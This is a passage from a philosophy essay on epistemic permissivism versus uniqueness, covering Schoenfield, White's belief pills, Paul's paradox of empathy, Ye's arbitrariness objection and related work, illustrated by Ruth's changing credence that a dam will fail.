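Schoenfield asks her readers to imagine programming a robot to form beliefs as accurately as possible. They can't tell it to believe truths, since its beliefs have to depend on its inputs, and they can't tell it to "be rational", since the instructions must be purely descriptive. They would instead program in the ways of forming beliefs that they regard as leading to accuracy. Schoenfield invents the word "rotional" for responses that are consistent with the ways of forming beliefs that a speaker regards as leading to accuracy.

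Schoenfield argues that, whatever people think about rationality, they should agree that more than one response can be rational. For example, hardly anyone's instructions would distinguish a credence of 0.632 from one of 0.633 that it will rain in Honolulu next New Year's Day. The same is true of outright belief. If every flying frog you have seen had a yellow underbelly, few people's instructions would have you believe that they all do after seeing seventeen but not after sixteen. General principles, such as spreading credence evenly over all the possibilities, may not give exact answers either, because there are often several equally natural ways to spread it. Schoenfield says that pessimism about deriving exact answers from such principles is justified and widespread, even among defenders of uniqueness.

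She then imagines a missionary who visits a prehistoric village with pills that give people the uniquely rational credences. The villagers are already rational, so the chief asks what the pills would add. The missionary can't promise that the rational credences are always more accurate, because rationality depends only on a person's evidence and state of mind, which can mislead. Instead, the missionary argues that a perfectly rational person has the rational credences and expects them to be the most accurate, and that the villagers ought to expect what a rational person expects.

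The chief objects that a rational person with a credence of 0.6 expects 0.6 to be the most accurate credence, but expects "the rational credence" to be the most accurate only if they are certain that it is 0.6. Similarly, someone who doesn't know that Clark Kent is Superman can be certain that Superman flies without being certain that Clark Kent does. The missionary admits that even perfectly rational people may be unsure whether the rational credence is 0.6, for instance after a reliable source has told them that they are often slightly off.

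Schoenfield doesn't regard this as a refutation. A defender of uniqueness could say it is simply a fact about rationality that people should expect being rational to lead to accuracy, much as they should expect credences that match the known chances to do so. But philosophers have defended the claim about chances at length, and she asks defenders of uniqueness to defend their claim in a similar way.

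Schoenfield's case depends heavily on people not having exact credences. Once Ruth has a credence of exactly 0.02, it seems she can no longer call 0.40 rational. Schoenfield discusses this in a footnote. A community could adopt the rule that nobody calls a rival credence rational once they have settled on their own, or it could let people set their own credence aside and ask what their remaining ways of forming beliefs would allow. She prefers the second practice, which would let Ruth call 0.40 rational before the switch but would give her no reason to switch.

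### Whether the dispute is verbal

In the conversation with Dogramaci and Horowitz, Schoenfield asks what view about accuracy they could be expressing when they say there is one rational credence in rain in Honolulu a hundred years from now. They can't name a credence they expect to be more accurate than all others, or give a purely descriptive rule that would pick one out. Dogramaci and Horowitz concede that if talk of rationality only expressed what a speaker now expects to be accurate, they could not call one credence uniquely rational here. But they use talk of rationality to make plans and recommendations, and where they have none to make, they say they don't know what is rational. They expect to learn more about what is rational as epistemologists discover more principles.

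They then argue that Schoenfield's permissivism is unstable. Suppose your attitude to a claim is the range from 0.4 to 0.7, and you regard every credence in it as at least as accurate as the range itself. You count them all as rational. If you then adopt 0.6 for fun, only 0.6 looks best to you, so you abandon permissivism and conclude that the evidence permits just one credence, even though you have learned nothing new.

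They illustrate the cost with a story about two advisers on two mountaintops who mark their disciples' beliefs with gold stars and red crosses. When the permissive adviser's own attitude is a range, she gives a gold star to any exact credence within it, while the other adviser gives no mark. Years later, a disciple returns to each adviser with a view about life on other planets, having forgotten nearly all the evidence for it. The permissive adviser has since settled on exact credences about this kind of evidence. These may differ from the ones she once approved, so she can't trust her own disciple.

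Schoenfield replies that the permissive adviser could also use three marks, calling beliefs "required", "irrational" or "permitted but not required" where the other adviser would give a star, a cross or no answer, respectively. The problem can also arise in the other adviser's society, because she and her disciple may drift to different exact credences. Schoenfield also asks what this adviser should do about imprecise credences, since almost everybody deserves a cross almost all the time if only exact credences can be rational.

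Schoenfield doubts that the two sides would ever act differently. Someone in Seattle, whose attitude to a claim is the range from 0.4 to 0.7, learns that people in colder places drift towards the upper part of that range and people in warmer places towards the lower part. Schoenfield thinks this shouldn't put them off moving to Massachusetts or Texas if they only want to be accurate, and that Dogramaci and Horowitz would have no more reason to stay than she would. The two sides would just describe the move differently. She concludes that either they don't really disagree or they disagree about the best use of the word "rational", and that the best use is at least partly an empirical matter.

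Dogramaci and Horowitz grant that deliberation and action will look mostly the same. But they take the permissive adviser's ability to copy the three marks as a sign that people need a notion on which only one response is rational, and they see no further use for "permitted". They accept the red crosses because they don't expect rationality to be common. Schoenfield answers that people can use the permissive notion to keep track of which ways of forming beliefs seem to lead to the truth, and she finds it a relief to admit that a concern for truth can leave several options open. All three agree that the answer depends on what talk of rationality is for and how it is connected with truth.

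The diagnosis is convincing for people who have the same credences and disagree only about what to call rational. It explains less about a switch like Ruth's. The move from Seattle looks harmless because it stays within an attitude the person already has, whereas Ruth's switch takes her well outside her current attitude. She would refuse the switch beforehand whether or not she believed in uniqueness.

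### What guidance uniqueness can give

Suppose Ruth does believe in uniqueness. At 0.02, if she trusts her own reasoning, she will conclude that her present standards are correct and that Owen has made a mistake. At 0.40, she will conclude that she used to make a mistake and has corrected it. She applies the same principle each time, that a switch is good if it moves towards the correct standards, but she gets opposite results because she has to use her current standards to work out which ones are correct. If anything, uniqueness makes the conflict sharper, because Ruth can no longer say that the other standpoint is as rational as her own.

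Suppose she is less sure of herself. Before the switch, she is 80 per cent confident that the file supports 0.02 and 20 per cent confident that it supports 0.40, and she averages the two with those weights. Her credence is then 0.8 × 0.02 + 0.2 × 0.40, or about 0.10. If the switch reverses her confidence in the two standards, the average becomes about 0.32. The gap is smaller than before but remains, because the weights also come from her standards. She would also be certain that her credence is not the rational one, since she thinks that only 0.02 or 0.40 could be.

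A believer in uniqueness has a reason to investigate that a permissivist may lack. If Ruth expects to move from 0.02 to 0.40 with no new evidence, she can infer that at least one of the two responses is mistaken, so she shouldn't treat the change like a change in her taste in food. She can look for a principle that one of them breaks. Violating some principles, such as keeping credences coherent and matching them to known chances, would count against a set of standards from either standpoint, though most moderate permissivists accept these principles too. Where such principles don't settle a question, as seems true of how many sound dams would get an alarming report, uniqueness implies that there is still a right answer but gives Ruth no way to find it.

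## The view that the old standards must approve the switch

Ruth may never find out which standards are correct, but if she can see the change coming, she still has to decide whether to let it happen. The obvious suggestion is that she should decide by her present standards. On this view, a switch is justified only if the person could have approved it beforehand. The argument is that Ruth wants to be right about the dam, not just to hold opinions that will satisfy the person she becomes, and her present standards are her best guide to which opinions are right.

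### White's belief pills

Roger White invented the belief-pill case to argue against permissivism, and Schoenfield retells it to answer his argument. One pill will make you believe a claim and another will make you believe its negation, and the two beliefs are equally rational. You can study the evidence and believe what you conclude, or you can take one of the pills at random. Anyone who wants the truth would rather study the evidence. But a permissivist seems unable to explain why, because a random pill leads to a rational belief just as surely as careful study does.

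Schoenfield replies that the explanation depends on how the pill works. It might change Ruth's belief but not her standards. She would then wake up with a credence of 0.40 while still thinking that about a quarter of sound dams get an alarming report. Her credence would conflict with how she weighs the file, and she would presumably return to 0.02 as soon as she redid the division. Since she thinks her standards lead towards the truth, she expects to do better by applying them than by taking a pill that overrides them.

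The pill might instead change the belief by changing the standards. Afterwards Ruth would find no conflict, because 0.40 would be correct by her new standards. Schoenfield thinks this pill is no more attractive than the other, because Ruth is choosing now and doesn't expect to do as well with the later standards as with her present ones. Her expected loss is 0.1640 with either pill and 0.0196 with neither. Tossing a coin between a pill for 0.02 and a pill for 0.40 gives an expected loss of 0.0918, nearly five times the loss from taking neither. Schoenfield grants that the pill and the evidence might look equally good from some neutral standpoint, but Ruth isn't choosing from a neutral standpoint.

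The argument also works for people who differ over James's two aims rather than over priors. Dandelet (2023), in *Arbitrary switching and concern for truth*, takes epistemic standards to be commitments about how much it matters to believe truths and to avoid errors. She treats a decision to change them as a special kind of transformative choice, which is a choice to undergo something that one knows will change one's core values or standards. In the earlier example, a person with a credence of 0.7 believes the claim when W is 1 and suspends judgment when W is 9. At either value, they would refuse a pill that moved them to the other, because by their current standards it would lower their expected score.

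### As rational, but further from the truth

White challenges the permissivist to say why anyone should believe a claim when believing its negation is just as rational. Schoenfield thinks that if this is a request for reasons, people can answer it in the ordinary way. Sally, the atheist, can point to the problem of evil and to the simplicity of a world without God. She can admit that a reasonable person might find replies to these arguments compelling, or be moved by the argument from design. She still thinks her own way of weighing these considerations is more likely to give her a true belief.

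This requires that one standard can be as rational as another and yet a worse guide to the truth. Schoenfield suggests that the principles of rationality are general, covering which kinds of consideration support which kinds of hypothesis but not exactly how much weight each consideration gets. Ruth and Owen both give some weight to the record and some to the engineer's argument, so both may satisfy every principle of rationality. They disagree about a factual question, how often engineers raise the alarm over sound dams, and Ruth thinks Owen is wrong about it.

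With credences, though, "more likely to lead to the truth" has to mean "higher in expected accuracy". Both before and after her switch, Ruth thinks the dam will probably hold, and if it does, 0.02 will turn out closer to the truth than 0.40. So from both standpoints she would say that her old credence will probably be the closer one, and even at 0.40 she gives that a 60 per cent chance. She keeps 0.40 because 0.02 would be so inaccurate if the dam failed. Schoenfield's more careful definition of truth-conducive standards uses expected scores, and on a strictly proper score Ruth would again favour 0.02 from the old standpoint and 0.40 from the new one.

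Schoenfield answers White's remaining question, about the standards themselves, by saying that Ruth has no reason to prefer her standards that is independent of them. Some critics call relying on them circular. But someone who believes there is a single correct set of standards, and thinks they have it, must also use those standards to defend it. Schoenfield says that requiring people to justify their most basic ways of reasoning without relying on them would lead to widespread scepticism.

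Schoenfield concedes in a note that believers in uniqueness have an argument that permissivists lack. Someone who believes that the one rational credence in the existence of pink elephants is 0.0023 can argue that they have judged many other matters rationally, that a good rational capacity best explains this, and that their credence about the elephants is therefore probably rational too. Ruth can't reason like this about how well her standards track the truth. On Schoenfield's account, no capacity leads some rational people and not others to the more accurate of several rational standards, so those who have the more accurate standards are just lucky. Schoenfield regards this as part of permissivism, not an objection to it.

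The believer's advantage is limited, since they need their own standards to decide which of their earlier judgments were rational. Even if Ruth admits that she was lucky, her position is awkward. She has to say that she happens to have the better of two equally rational ways of reading the report, while knowing that if she switches, she will say the same about the other one.

Some people can claim more than luck, because they know that they are right. Fantl argues in *The Limitations of the Open Mind* that if you know an argument against your view is misleading, you ordinarily shouldn't engage with it open-mindedly. On Fantl's definition, you are open-minded towards an argument only if you are willing to lose some confidence in your view should you spend time on the argument, find every step compelling and be unable to locate a flaw. Nobody should be willing to lose confidence in this way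 over a trick proof that 1 = 0, and Fantl extends the point to controversial questions in politics and religion.

Fantl adds that knowledge survives such arguments most easily when they use techniques that the listener can't reliably assess. This gives some support to Ruth's old norm about base rates, since she is not an engineer and might well miss a flaw in an argument about soil. But she doesn't know that the report is misleading. She gives it a one-in-fifty chance of being right about the dam, and it would be unwise to treat that as zero. Fantl's principle is also hard to apply to oneself, because people who are sure but mistaken will think it covers them.

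### When assessing the evidence changes the judge

Ruth can easily refuse White's pills. They contain no information, so by her own standards she loses nothing. In *The Paradox of Empathy* (2021), the philosopher L. A. Paul discusses harder cases, in which people can get the evidence only through an experience that may change how they judge it.

Paul starts from the claim that fairness to people with alien beliefs often requires more than listening to them. You may have to imagine their life from the inside, which she calls taking their "epistemic stance", before you can tell whether their experience supports what they say. Doing this can correct your beliefs and your moral judgments. It can also be a transformative experience, meaning that it teaches you something you could not have learned without it, as seeing red for the first time does, and also changes something central to what you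 care about. Paul suggests that for many people, continuing to reason as they do now is one of these central things.

Paul illustrates the danger by changing the story of Ulysses. In Homer, Ulysses has himself tied to the mast so that he can hear the Sirens without wrecking the ship. The song deranges him, but he recovers once the ship has passed the island. In Paul's version, the song causes no shipwreck but permanently changes those who hear it. They report that it has put them in touch with a deep truth. People who haven't heard it think the hearers have lost their powers of judgment and can't tell that they have. No neutral observer can settle who is right. Ulysses would like to find out what the song would do to him by imagining it first, but imagining it accurately would have the same effect as hearing it.

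Paul thinks that religious sceptics and believers can be in this position. The believer tells the sceptic that he will not find the evidence for God unless he opens himself to it, perhaps by going to church or reading scripture. Paul draws on John Calvin's idea, defended more recently by Alvin Plantinga, that human beings have a sense of the divine that works somewhat like perception. On this view, a description of the experience cannot replace having it, just as a description of honey cannot tell you how it tastes. The sceptic refuses because he fears becoming someone who sees evidence where he now thinks there is none, not because he fears evidence that would persuade him by his present standards.

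Paul says that comparing this with hypnosis would be too crude, because if the believer is right, the sceptic's new belief would be a natural response to what he had experienced, like concluding that it is raining when drops fall on your head. But by the sceptic's current standards, what the believer calls the awakening of a sense is the decay of a mind. The believer has the corresponding fear about entering sympathetically into the sceptic's point of view.

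So a commitment to truth gives each of them reason both to be open to new evidence and to avoid an experience that might ruin their judgment. Paul calls this the epistemic paradox of empathy, and describes a moral version in which compassion replaces truth. She ends by admitting that she has defended the rationality of closed-mindedness, a result she finds "repugnant", and that she has no plausible counter-argument.

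If Ruth could be sure of responding to new evidence by conditionalizing her present prior, she would never expect free evidence to make her less accurate. But the experiences Paul describes may replace her prior at the same time as they give her evidence, and then she no longer has this assurance.

Paul also gives the sceptic another reason to refuse: the convert would be too alien for him to regard as his own future self. She thinks preserving oneself in this sense outweighs gathering evidence. Perhaps it does, but this is a reason of self-interest and would apply even if the sceptic expected the convert to be right. It also has little bearing on Ruth, who would still be herself if she trusted engineers more. So the case for judging by one's present standards has to rest on the fear of error.

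### Whether the view forbids good changes

If people should refuse whatever would corrupt their judgment by their current standards, it seems they should refuse every fundamental change of standards, even though some of these changes appear to be among the best things that happen to people's minds. In *Risking Belief*, Schwenkler raises this worry about conversions, which are large changes in beliefs central to a person's outlook. People can't choose such beliefs at will, but they do choose what to read and whom to spend time with, which affects what they come to believe.

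Schwenkler describes a secret agent who is about to infiltrate an extremist group and worries that its members will soften her opposition to their ideology. Her caution seems sensible. He also describes a religious fundamentalist who worries that too sympathetic an account of modern science will damage her faith, and her caution seems dogmatic. Both treat the belief at risk as true and count its loss as harm. Schwenkler concludes that this attitude may sometimes be rational but can't be right in general, because it makes people respond badly to opportunities to learn. He doesn't recommend ignoring such risks either, since that would be safe only if people responded rationally to whatever they encountered, and false views can strike them as perfectly reasonable.

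A defender of the old standards can reply that the view forbids much less than this objection assumes. Its verdict depends on whether Ruth expects the change to depend on the truth. Suppose she can take a course in soil mechanics that will either bring her round to Owen's standards, and so to 0.40, or leave her at 0.02. She thinks that if the dam is going to fail, the course has an 80 per cent chance of bringing her round. If she thinks the chance is the same when the dam is sound, her expected loss is about 0.135 if she takes the course and 0.0196 if she doesn't, so she should stay at home. But she may think the course would teach her to see through a bad argument, and so would have only a 5 per cent chance of bringing her round if the dam is sound. Her expected loss from taking it then falls to about 0.018, and she should enrol.

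Below a break-even figure of about 6 per cent, Ruth's old standards approve of taking the course, even though it may replace them. By those standards, she would do slightly better still if she could treat her change of mind as evidence and stop at about 0.25, but going all the way to 0.40 still beats skipping the course. The secret agent can refuse on the same grounds, since she expects the extremists' company to influence her whether or not they are right.

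This reply doesn't help the fundamentalist, who will say that science books persuade readers whether or not the books are true. She bases that judgement on the standards that the books would change. The reply therefore allows good changes only for people who can already recognise a trustworthy process.

Another reply is that a true belief on one question has limited value. Schoenfield says that a person concerned with the truth about a particular claim would refuse the pill, but people have other concerns. They may want to understand a friend, or be willing to lose one truth to gain many others. Schwenkler allows the dogmatist this kind of trade-off, but points out that she has less room for it the more central the threatened belief is to her life. In the extreme case, losing the belief seems to her like a kind of death, and nothing could be worth the risk. Webb and Rosenbaum (2025), in *Unbound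 Odysseus*, approach Paul's paradox from developmental psychoanalysis and describe four ways of relating to other people that affect whether someone seeks or fears transformation. This might help explain why one sceptic goes to church and another won't, but it doesn't give either of them grounds to expect to find the truth there.

A defender of this view can accept that some changes of standards are good even though nobody could have approved them in advance. A foolish bet may win, and a change of standards may bring someone closer to the truth even though they had every reason to avoid it. That seems right about the decision, but it also means that showing the decision to switch was wrong by a person's old standards does not settle whether the switch was an improvement.

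### Whether the view entrenches every switch

The other objection is that the argument applies equally to someone who has already switched. At 0.40, Ruth would refuse a pill that restored her old standards. Schoenfield accepts this consequence and summarises it as "don't take the pill, but if you do, don't worry about having taken it."

She recognises that this sounds inconsistent, and attributes that impression to a version of the reflection principle, on which you should hold an attitude now if you know that you will later hold it rationally and without having lost any information. Your later self seems like an expert who knows at least as much as you do. By this principle, if Ruth foresaw that she would rationally arrive at 0.40, she should adopt it at once, and refusing the pill would make no sense.

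Schoenfield argues that a permissivist should reject this principle, because knowledge and rationality aren't enough to make someone worth deferring to. An atheist may grant that the local priest is rational and knows the Bible far better than she does, but still not defer to him about whether Jesus performed miracles, because he weighs the evidence differently. Likewise, under the principle Schoenfield calls Permissive Reflection, you should defer to your future self only if that self will have your present standards. Ruth at 0.02 therefore has no duty to follow Ruth at 0.40 and, it seems, the same reasoning applies in reverse.

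This removes the inconsistency, but at a price. The argument from the pills tells people to use the standards they have, and "the standards they have" picks out the old ones before the switch and the new ones after it. It gives the old standards no authority over a person who has left them behind. If Ruth's switch took her to standards that are in fact irrational, she would still think them the best available and refuse to give them up. Schoenfield's reassurance covers only people who have moved between rational standards. (Whether the accidental cause of a belief should shake someone's confidence in it is a further matter, on which Schoenfield also has a view.)

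Someone who wants the old standards to keep their authority therefore needs another argument. They might say that each person is bound by their original prior. But Ruth's standards when she read the file need not have been her original ones. Suppose that as a student she trusted engineers as much as Owen does, and came to prefer base rates only in middle age. Her recent switch would then return her to her earlier standards, and under the rule she should keep 0.40. Going back further would mean judging the switch by the standards she had as a small child.

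They might also propose that Ruth bind herself in advance, as Ulysses did. While her credence is still 0.02, she could write a letter telling her later self to discount whatever she has come to think about engineers. Homer's Ulysses can endorse the ropes both before the song and after he has recovered from it. Ruth, like Paul's Ulysses, will not recover in that sense. When she opens the letter with a credence of 0.40, she will learn nothing new about the dam, and she will think her earlier self gave the engineer's report too little weight. The letter could still work if she had given a colleague the power to enforce it, for instance by casting her vote, but this would constrain her actions without changing her credence.

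## The view that neither standpoint has priority

If Ruth's old standards lose their authority when she gives them up, and her new ones have none until she adopts them, then perhaps neither standpoint always has priority. Ye (2019) defends a view of this kind in *The Arbitrariness Objection Against Permissivism*. She argues that people who know that two beliefs are equally rational may choose between them arbitrarily, and may even plan to swap one for the other later without any new evidence. Most other permissivists try to rebut the charge that their view allows such arbitrariness, but Ye accepts it.

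### The arbitrariness objection

Ye imagines a juror who has carefully studied the evidence and believes that the defendant, Jack, is guilty. Half of the jurors, with the same evidence, think he is not. Suppose the juror learns that both beliefs are rational. The belief in Jack's guilt is then no more rational than the alternative, so it is unclear what good reason the juror has to keep it. The juror might keep it out of habit, or because it helps them sleep, or because a coin landed heads, but none of these reasons bears on whether Jack did it. Ye calls a choice of belief arbitrary if the person makes it on irrelevant grounds like these, so a choice made from habit is arbitrary even though it isn't random.

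The objection then has two premises:

1. If you learn that the contrary belief is just as rational as your own, you can keep your own only arbitrarily.
2. It is never rational to hold a belief that you can choose only arbitrarily.

If both are true, the juror has to suspend judgment, and no belief stays rational once the person holding it discovers that its rival is equally rational. That would be awkward for permissivists, many of whom want to cite this discovery as a reason to keep their beliefs when others disagree.

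The usual answer is that the juror's standards single out one of the two beliefs. But the same problem arises for the standards. If "standard" replaces "belief" in both premises, it follows that nobody can rationally hold a standard once they know that a rival is equally rational. If Ruth grants that Owen's way of reading alarming reports is as rational as her own, she has to stop using her own. If she switched to Owen's, the same argument would require her to give that up too.

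Simpson (2017), in *Permissivism and the Arbitrariness Objection*, illustrates the problem with a bet. Someone has a credence of 0.6 in a claim but thinks 0.2 would be equally rational, and is offered a bet that returns $2 for every $1 staked if the claim is true. At 0.6 they expect to gain 20 cents on the dollar, and at 0.2 they would expect to lose 60 cents. Simpson finds it hard to see how they can decide, since both figures follow from their own judgments. This seems overstated, because people calculate expected gains with the credences they have, not with every credence they would consider rational in someone else. Still, anyone who is about to spend a company's money draining a reservoir, and who admits that leaving it full would be just as rational, should expect to be asked why they are acting on one credence and not the other.

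### Circular support for one's own standards

Schoenfield's answer was that Ruth can think her own standards more likely to lead to the truth while granting that Owen's are equally rational. Ye argues that this reason isn't available to Ruth when she needs it. On Schoenfield's account, believing that a standard is the best guide to the truth is part of having that standard. So it is rational for Ruth to believe this about her standard only if it is rational for her to hold the standard. Everyone can agree that it was rational before she learned that Owen's was equally good in this respect. The question is whether it still is, and her defence would have to go like this:

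- It is still rational for me to hold my standard.
- So it is still rational for me to believe that my standard is the better guide to the truth.
- So I have a good reason to keep it.
- So it is still rational for me to hold it.

The argument's conclusion is the same as its first premise. Ye thinks this is worse than using a rule to argue that the rule is reliable, a kind of circularity that some philosophers consider harmless. She makes the same complaint about Bayesians who say that conditionalizing their own prior maximises expected accuracy, since it does so only when they calculate the expectation with that prior.

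Ye gives two answers to Schoenfield's warning that a ban on such reasoning would lead to scepticism. First, a person can sometimes defend a narrow standard, such as a way of reading engineers' reports, by using other standards that nobody has questioned. Second, people don't need to defend their standards until they learn that a rival is equally good or better in some important respect. For example, they may go on expecting the future to resemble the past, without arguing for it, because they haven't learned that expecting the opposite is just as rational.

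Schoenfield could use the second answer to support her own view. Ruth has learned that Owen's standard is as rational as hers, but not that it is as good a guide to the truth. If people may trust their standards until they learn otherwise, Schoenfield could argue, Ruth may go on trusting hers to be the better guide. Ye's reason for disagreeing is that rationality and truth are hard to separate for someone deciding what to believe. It would be odd for Ruth to think "it would be rational for me to believe this, but it isn't true". This reason is more convincing when both beliefs are rational for Ruth herself than when one is rational only for Owen, so it gives more support to an argument about whether Ruth may switch standards than to one about whether she may disagree with Owen.

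### What makes a standard one's own

Permissivists who appeal to standards usually hold that Ruth must reason by hers, although Owen's are just as rational. Li (2018), in *The Demands of Epistemic Rationality*, argues that immodesty can't explain this requirement. Immodesty means that Ruth will rate her standards best if she uses them, but that doesn't show that she has to use them. Li illustrates this with a deliberately silly theory on which black-haired people have one rational standard and blonde people have another. A black-haired person who trusts the blonde standard isn't inconsistent, because no belief can conflict with having black hair.

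A serious theory needs to find something that ordinary people have and that has authority over how they reason. If having a standard means believing that it is the best guide to the truth, it is obvious why using a different one would be irrational, but few people have any beliefs about epistemic standards. If it means being disposed to form beliefs in a certain way, then nearly everybody has a standard, but nobody could ever fall short of it. For example, someone who is unconsciously biased against women, and would be ashamed to find out, would count as having sexist standards. Li therefore considers a refinement in which a person's standard is the simplest pattern that fits most of their dispositions, so that the exceptions can count as lapses.

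Even then, it is unclear what is wrong with departing from the pattern. Li gives the example of a tennis player who has nearly perfected one style of play but plays flawlessly in another every leap day. She may be making life hard for herself, but she doesn't play any worse on leap day. If reasoning were like this, Ruth could reason as Owen does for a day without making a mistake.

Li leaves aside whether people may change their standards permanently, but the example bears on that too. If Ruth's standards are only her habits of reasoning, and Owen's habits are equally good, her standards give her no reason to refuse a switch or to regret one. Most people will feel that Ruth's belief about a dam matters more than a tennis player's style. Li agrees that picking and choosing is more absurd with beliefs than in tennis, which is why the lack of an explanation is a problem for permissivists.

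### Reasons that do not depend on the standard

Perhaps Ruth could find a reason to prefer her standard that she would accept whichever standard she held. She would need to point to some feature that makes a standard better for forming beliefs, and that her standard has but Owen's lacks. Ye doesn't claim to prove that no such feature exists, but she sees three difficulties.

Ruth can't appeal to any of the obvious features to give her standard priority over Owen's. She can't say that only her standard is rational or reasonable, because she has granted that Owen's is too. She can't appeal to reliability either, because if she held Owen's standard, she would think that one was reliable instead. It is hard to think of a relevant feature that isn't closely connected with either rationality or truth.

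Another difficulty is that a successful reason would probably mean Ruth was no longer choosing between equally rational standards. If people who held Owen's standard could see that Ruth's was better, his standard would recommend hers over itself. It would then fail the test of immodesty and probably wouldn't be rational.

Ye also doubts that everyone who needs such a reason would have one. A feature that gave Ruth a reason to keep her standard might be missing from the standard of someone else in her position, who would still be choosing arbitrarily.

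### Choosing arbitrarily

Having rejected these replies to the first premise, Ye attacks the second. Choosing arbitrarily between actions is often fine. If driving and walking are equally good ways to get home, you can toss a coin. Choosing without looking for reasons is normally a bad idea because one option may turn out to be better, but here you already know that neither is. Ye thinks the same can be true of beliefs. Suppose that one theory is slightly simpler and another fits the data slightly better, and that there is no uniquely rational way to trade simplicity against fit. If you know that the theories explain the data equally well, then on this view you may just pick one.

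One objection is that a coin toss between a belief and its negation leads to the truth only half the time. Ye replies that permissivists can't require rational methods to be reliable. Two methods that draw opposite conclusions from the same kind of evidence can't both be right most of the time, so the requirement would rule out permissivism from the start. She thinks that knowing a coin toss is unreliable matters only if you have reason to think that something else would do better. Once you have examined the evidence and found that it permits both beliefs, the only alternative is to suspend judgment. If a true belief scores 1, a false belief −1 and suspended judgment 0, a coin toss scores 0 on average, the same as suspending judgment.

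The tie depends on those numbers. In Easwaran's terms, where a true belief gains R and a false one loses W, the toss has an expected score of (R − W)/2. If R is 1 and W is 9, the score is −4, and suspending judgment is better. Ye argues that errors usually seem worse than missed truths only because of their practical consequences, and that there may be no purely epistemic reason to weight errors more heavily. Even if she is right, arbitrary belief only ties with suspending judgment.

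Ye assumes that her defence extends to credences, where it is harder to sustain. Suppose that Ruth is undecided and gives the two ways of reading the report equal weight, so her credence is 0.21, halfway between them. On the quadratic score, she expects to lose 0.1659 if she stays there and 0.2020 if she moves to either 0.02 or 0.40, so she expects to do better by staying. Ye reports in a note that Schoenfield answers a similar objection by saying that an undecided person may not have a precise credence. If Ruth's attitude is the whole range from 0.02 to 0.40, she can pick a credence in it without expecting to do worse. That is a plausible defence of someone who is still undecided, but it doesn't help if Ruth has already settled on 0.02 and expects 0.40 to do worse.

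It also doesn't remove an oddity that appears after the choice. Skipper (2022), in *Can Arbitrary Beliefs be Rational?*, shows that three attractive claims can't all be true: that arbitrary beliefs can be rational, that rationality requires immodesty, and that it is irrational to credit yourself with a certain sort of lucky guess. Suppose Ruth tosses a coin and adopts 0.40. She now expects 0.40 to be more accurate than 0.02, and she knows that the coin had nothing to do with the dam. She has to conclude that it happened to pick the better credence. To show how strange this could become, Skipper imagines someone who takes ten pills at random from a jar in which half the pills cause true beliefs and half cause false ones. They regard each resulting belief as true, so they end up thinking that all ten pills were the good kind, against odds of about a thousand to one.

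Ruth's luck would be less striking, since at 0.40 she still thinks 0.02 is more likely than not to be closer to the truth. But Skipper points out that starting from a range doesn't solve the problem, because people who settle on a precise credence will then prefer it to the others they could have picked. He leans towards giving up the claim that arbitrary beliefs can be rational, though he doesn't argue that the other two solutions are worse.

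### Planning a switch

The objection Ye takes most seriously concerns plans. Suppose someone knows that believing it will rain and believing it won't are equally rational, and they settle on believing it will by tossing a coin. The next day they have learned nothing more about the weather. They remember the toss, but it gives them no reason to stick with its result, so they may switch. They could have foreseen this, so it seems they could have planned the switch from the start. But someone who believes it will rain and wants true beliefs would then be planning to believe something they think is false. There is nothing similarly wrong with ordering pizza today and planning to order steak tomorrow.

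Permissivists might say that norms of consistency over time forbid the plan, but Ye doubts that these norms bind people who know that their earlier belief was arbitrary. She instead denies that a plan must make sense from a person's present point of view. Her model is the decision to have a child. Someone who now cares more about a career than family life may know that parenthood would reverse this. Having a child would be a mistake by their present values but a very good decision by the values they would have as a parent.

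According to standard decision theory, you should choose the option with the highest expected utility, where utilities measure how much you value each outcome. But *L. A. Paul on transformative experience and decision theory II* (2014) points out that the theory doesn't specify which utilities to use if you know that yours will change. Sometimes it seems right to use your present utilities, sometimes your future ones, and sometimes both. Ye cites Pettigrew's *Transformative experience and decision theory* for the point that it is unclear why present values should always take priority, and she extends this point to beliefs. If Ruth knows that 0.02 and 0.40 are equally rational, she can't reject a plan to switch on the grounds that 0.40 is further from the truth, because that judgement already favours her present point of view.

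Ye's view opposes the case for refusing the belief pill, which assumed that Ruth has to decide by her present standards. On Ye's view, she may either refuse the switch or plan it. Ye's argument also allows her to switch back and then switch again, provided that she still knows that both responses are rational and gets no new evidence that favours one of them. A board that followed Ruth's advice could therefore drain the reservoir in March, refill it in April and drain it again in May, without any news about the dam.

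### Whether beliefs are like values

A career and a family can both make for a good life, but if one person believes that it will rain and another believes that it won't, one of them must be wrong. Ye accepts this difference between values and beliefs, but replies that it doesn't give anyone a reason to favour the belief they have now. If you set your present belief aside, you have no more reason to think it true than to think the other true. She adds that she compared beliefs with values only to show that people don't always have to favour their current point of view, and that the example of values can show this even if several sets of values can be correct and contrary beliefs can't.

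This is a good reply to anyone who thinks the present belief has priority simply because there is only one truth. But the difference between beliefs and values causes problems for Ye in two other places.

One difference is that the best reason for taking future values seriously has no obvious counterpart for future beliefs. If you have a child, how well your life goes will depend partly on what you care about as a parent, so coming to love family life helps make having the child a good choice. By contrast, Ruth can't make 0.40 more accurate by coming to approve of it. Its accuracy depends only on what happens to the dam, so if she wants to be right, it doesn't matter that her future self will feel right.

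The other is what happens when people set their present beliefs aside, as Ye's reply asks them to. Someone who does this and finds no reason to favour either side is unsure and would naturally stay unsure, and on the quadratic score a middling credence was the better choice. But a person who sees the merits of both a career and children can choose one life and enjoy it fully without being mistaken about anything.

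Pettigrew's later *Choosing for Changing Selves I* proposes that people who expect their values to change should decide as if they were a collective made up of their different selves. If Ruth treated her credences this way and gave her two selves equal weight, their opposite verdicts on the switch would cancel out, because they are equally strong on the quadratic score. The collective would be indifferent between 0.02 and 0.40, but it would prefer its own credence, 0.21, to both. Neither standpoint would have priority, and Ruth would still have no reason to switch from one to the other.

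Li makes a related point about Titelbaum and Kopec's model, which has 100 rational standards and 100 bodies of evidence that permit more than one belief. Each standard leads to the truth on 90 of the bodies of evidence, and on each body of evidence 90 of the standards lead to the truth. You could then use any standard you liked and be 90 per cent confident of the result. Li objects that you could do better by working out which belief each standard supports and adopting the one that most of them support, which would be right every time. If people think that several standards are equally good guides, they therefore have a reason to consult them all instead of picking one. Li suggests that rationality may not require this much, and that a person who uses a single good standard does well enough as long as they haven't worked out that most standards support a different belief. That would excuse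 Ruth if she had never thought about Owen's standards, but she knows all about them.

Ye's view is most convincing about choices that people can't postpone or settle by compromise, such as which of two theories to develop over the next five years. But that is a choice about what to do, and a scientist can make it without believing the chosen theory is true.

### Standards that suit a person's abilities

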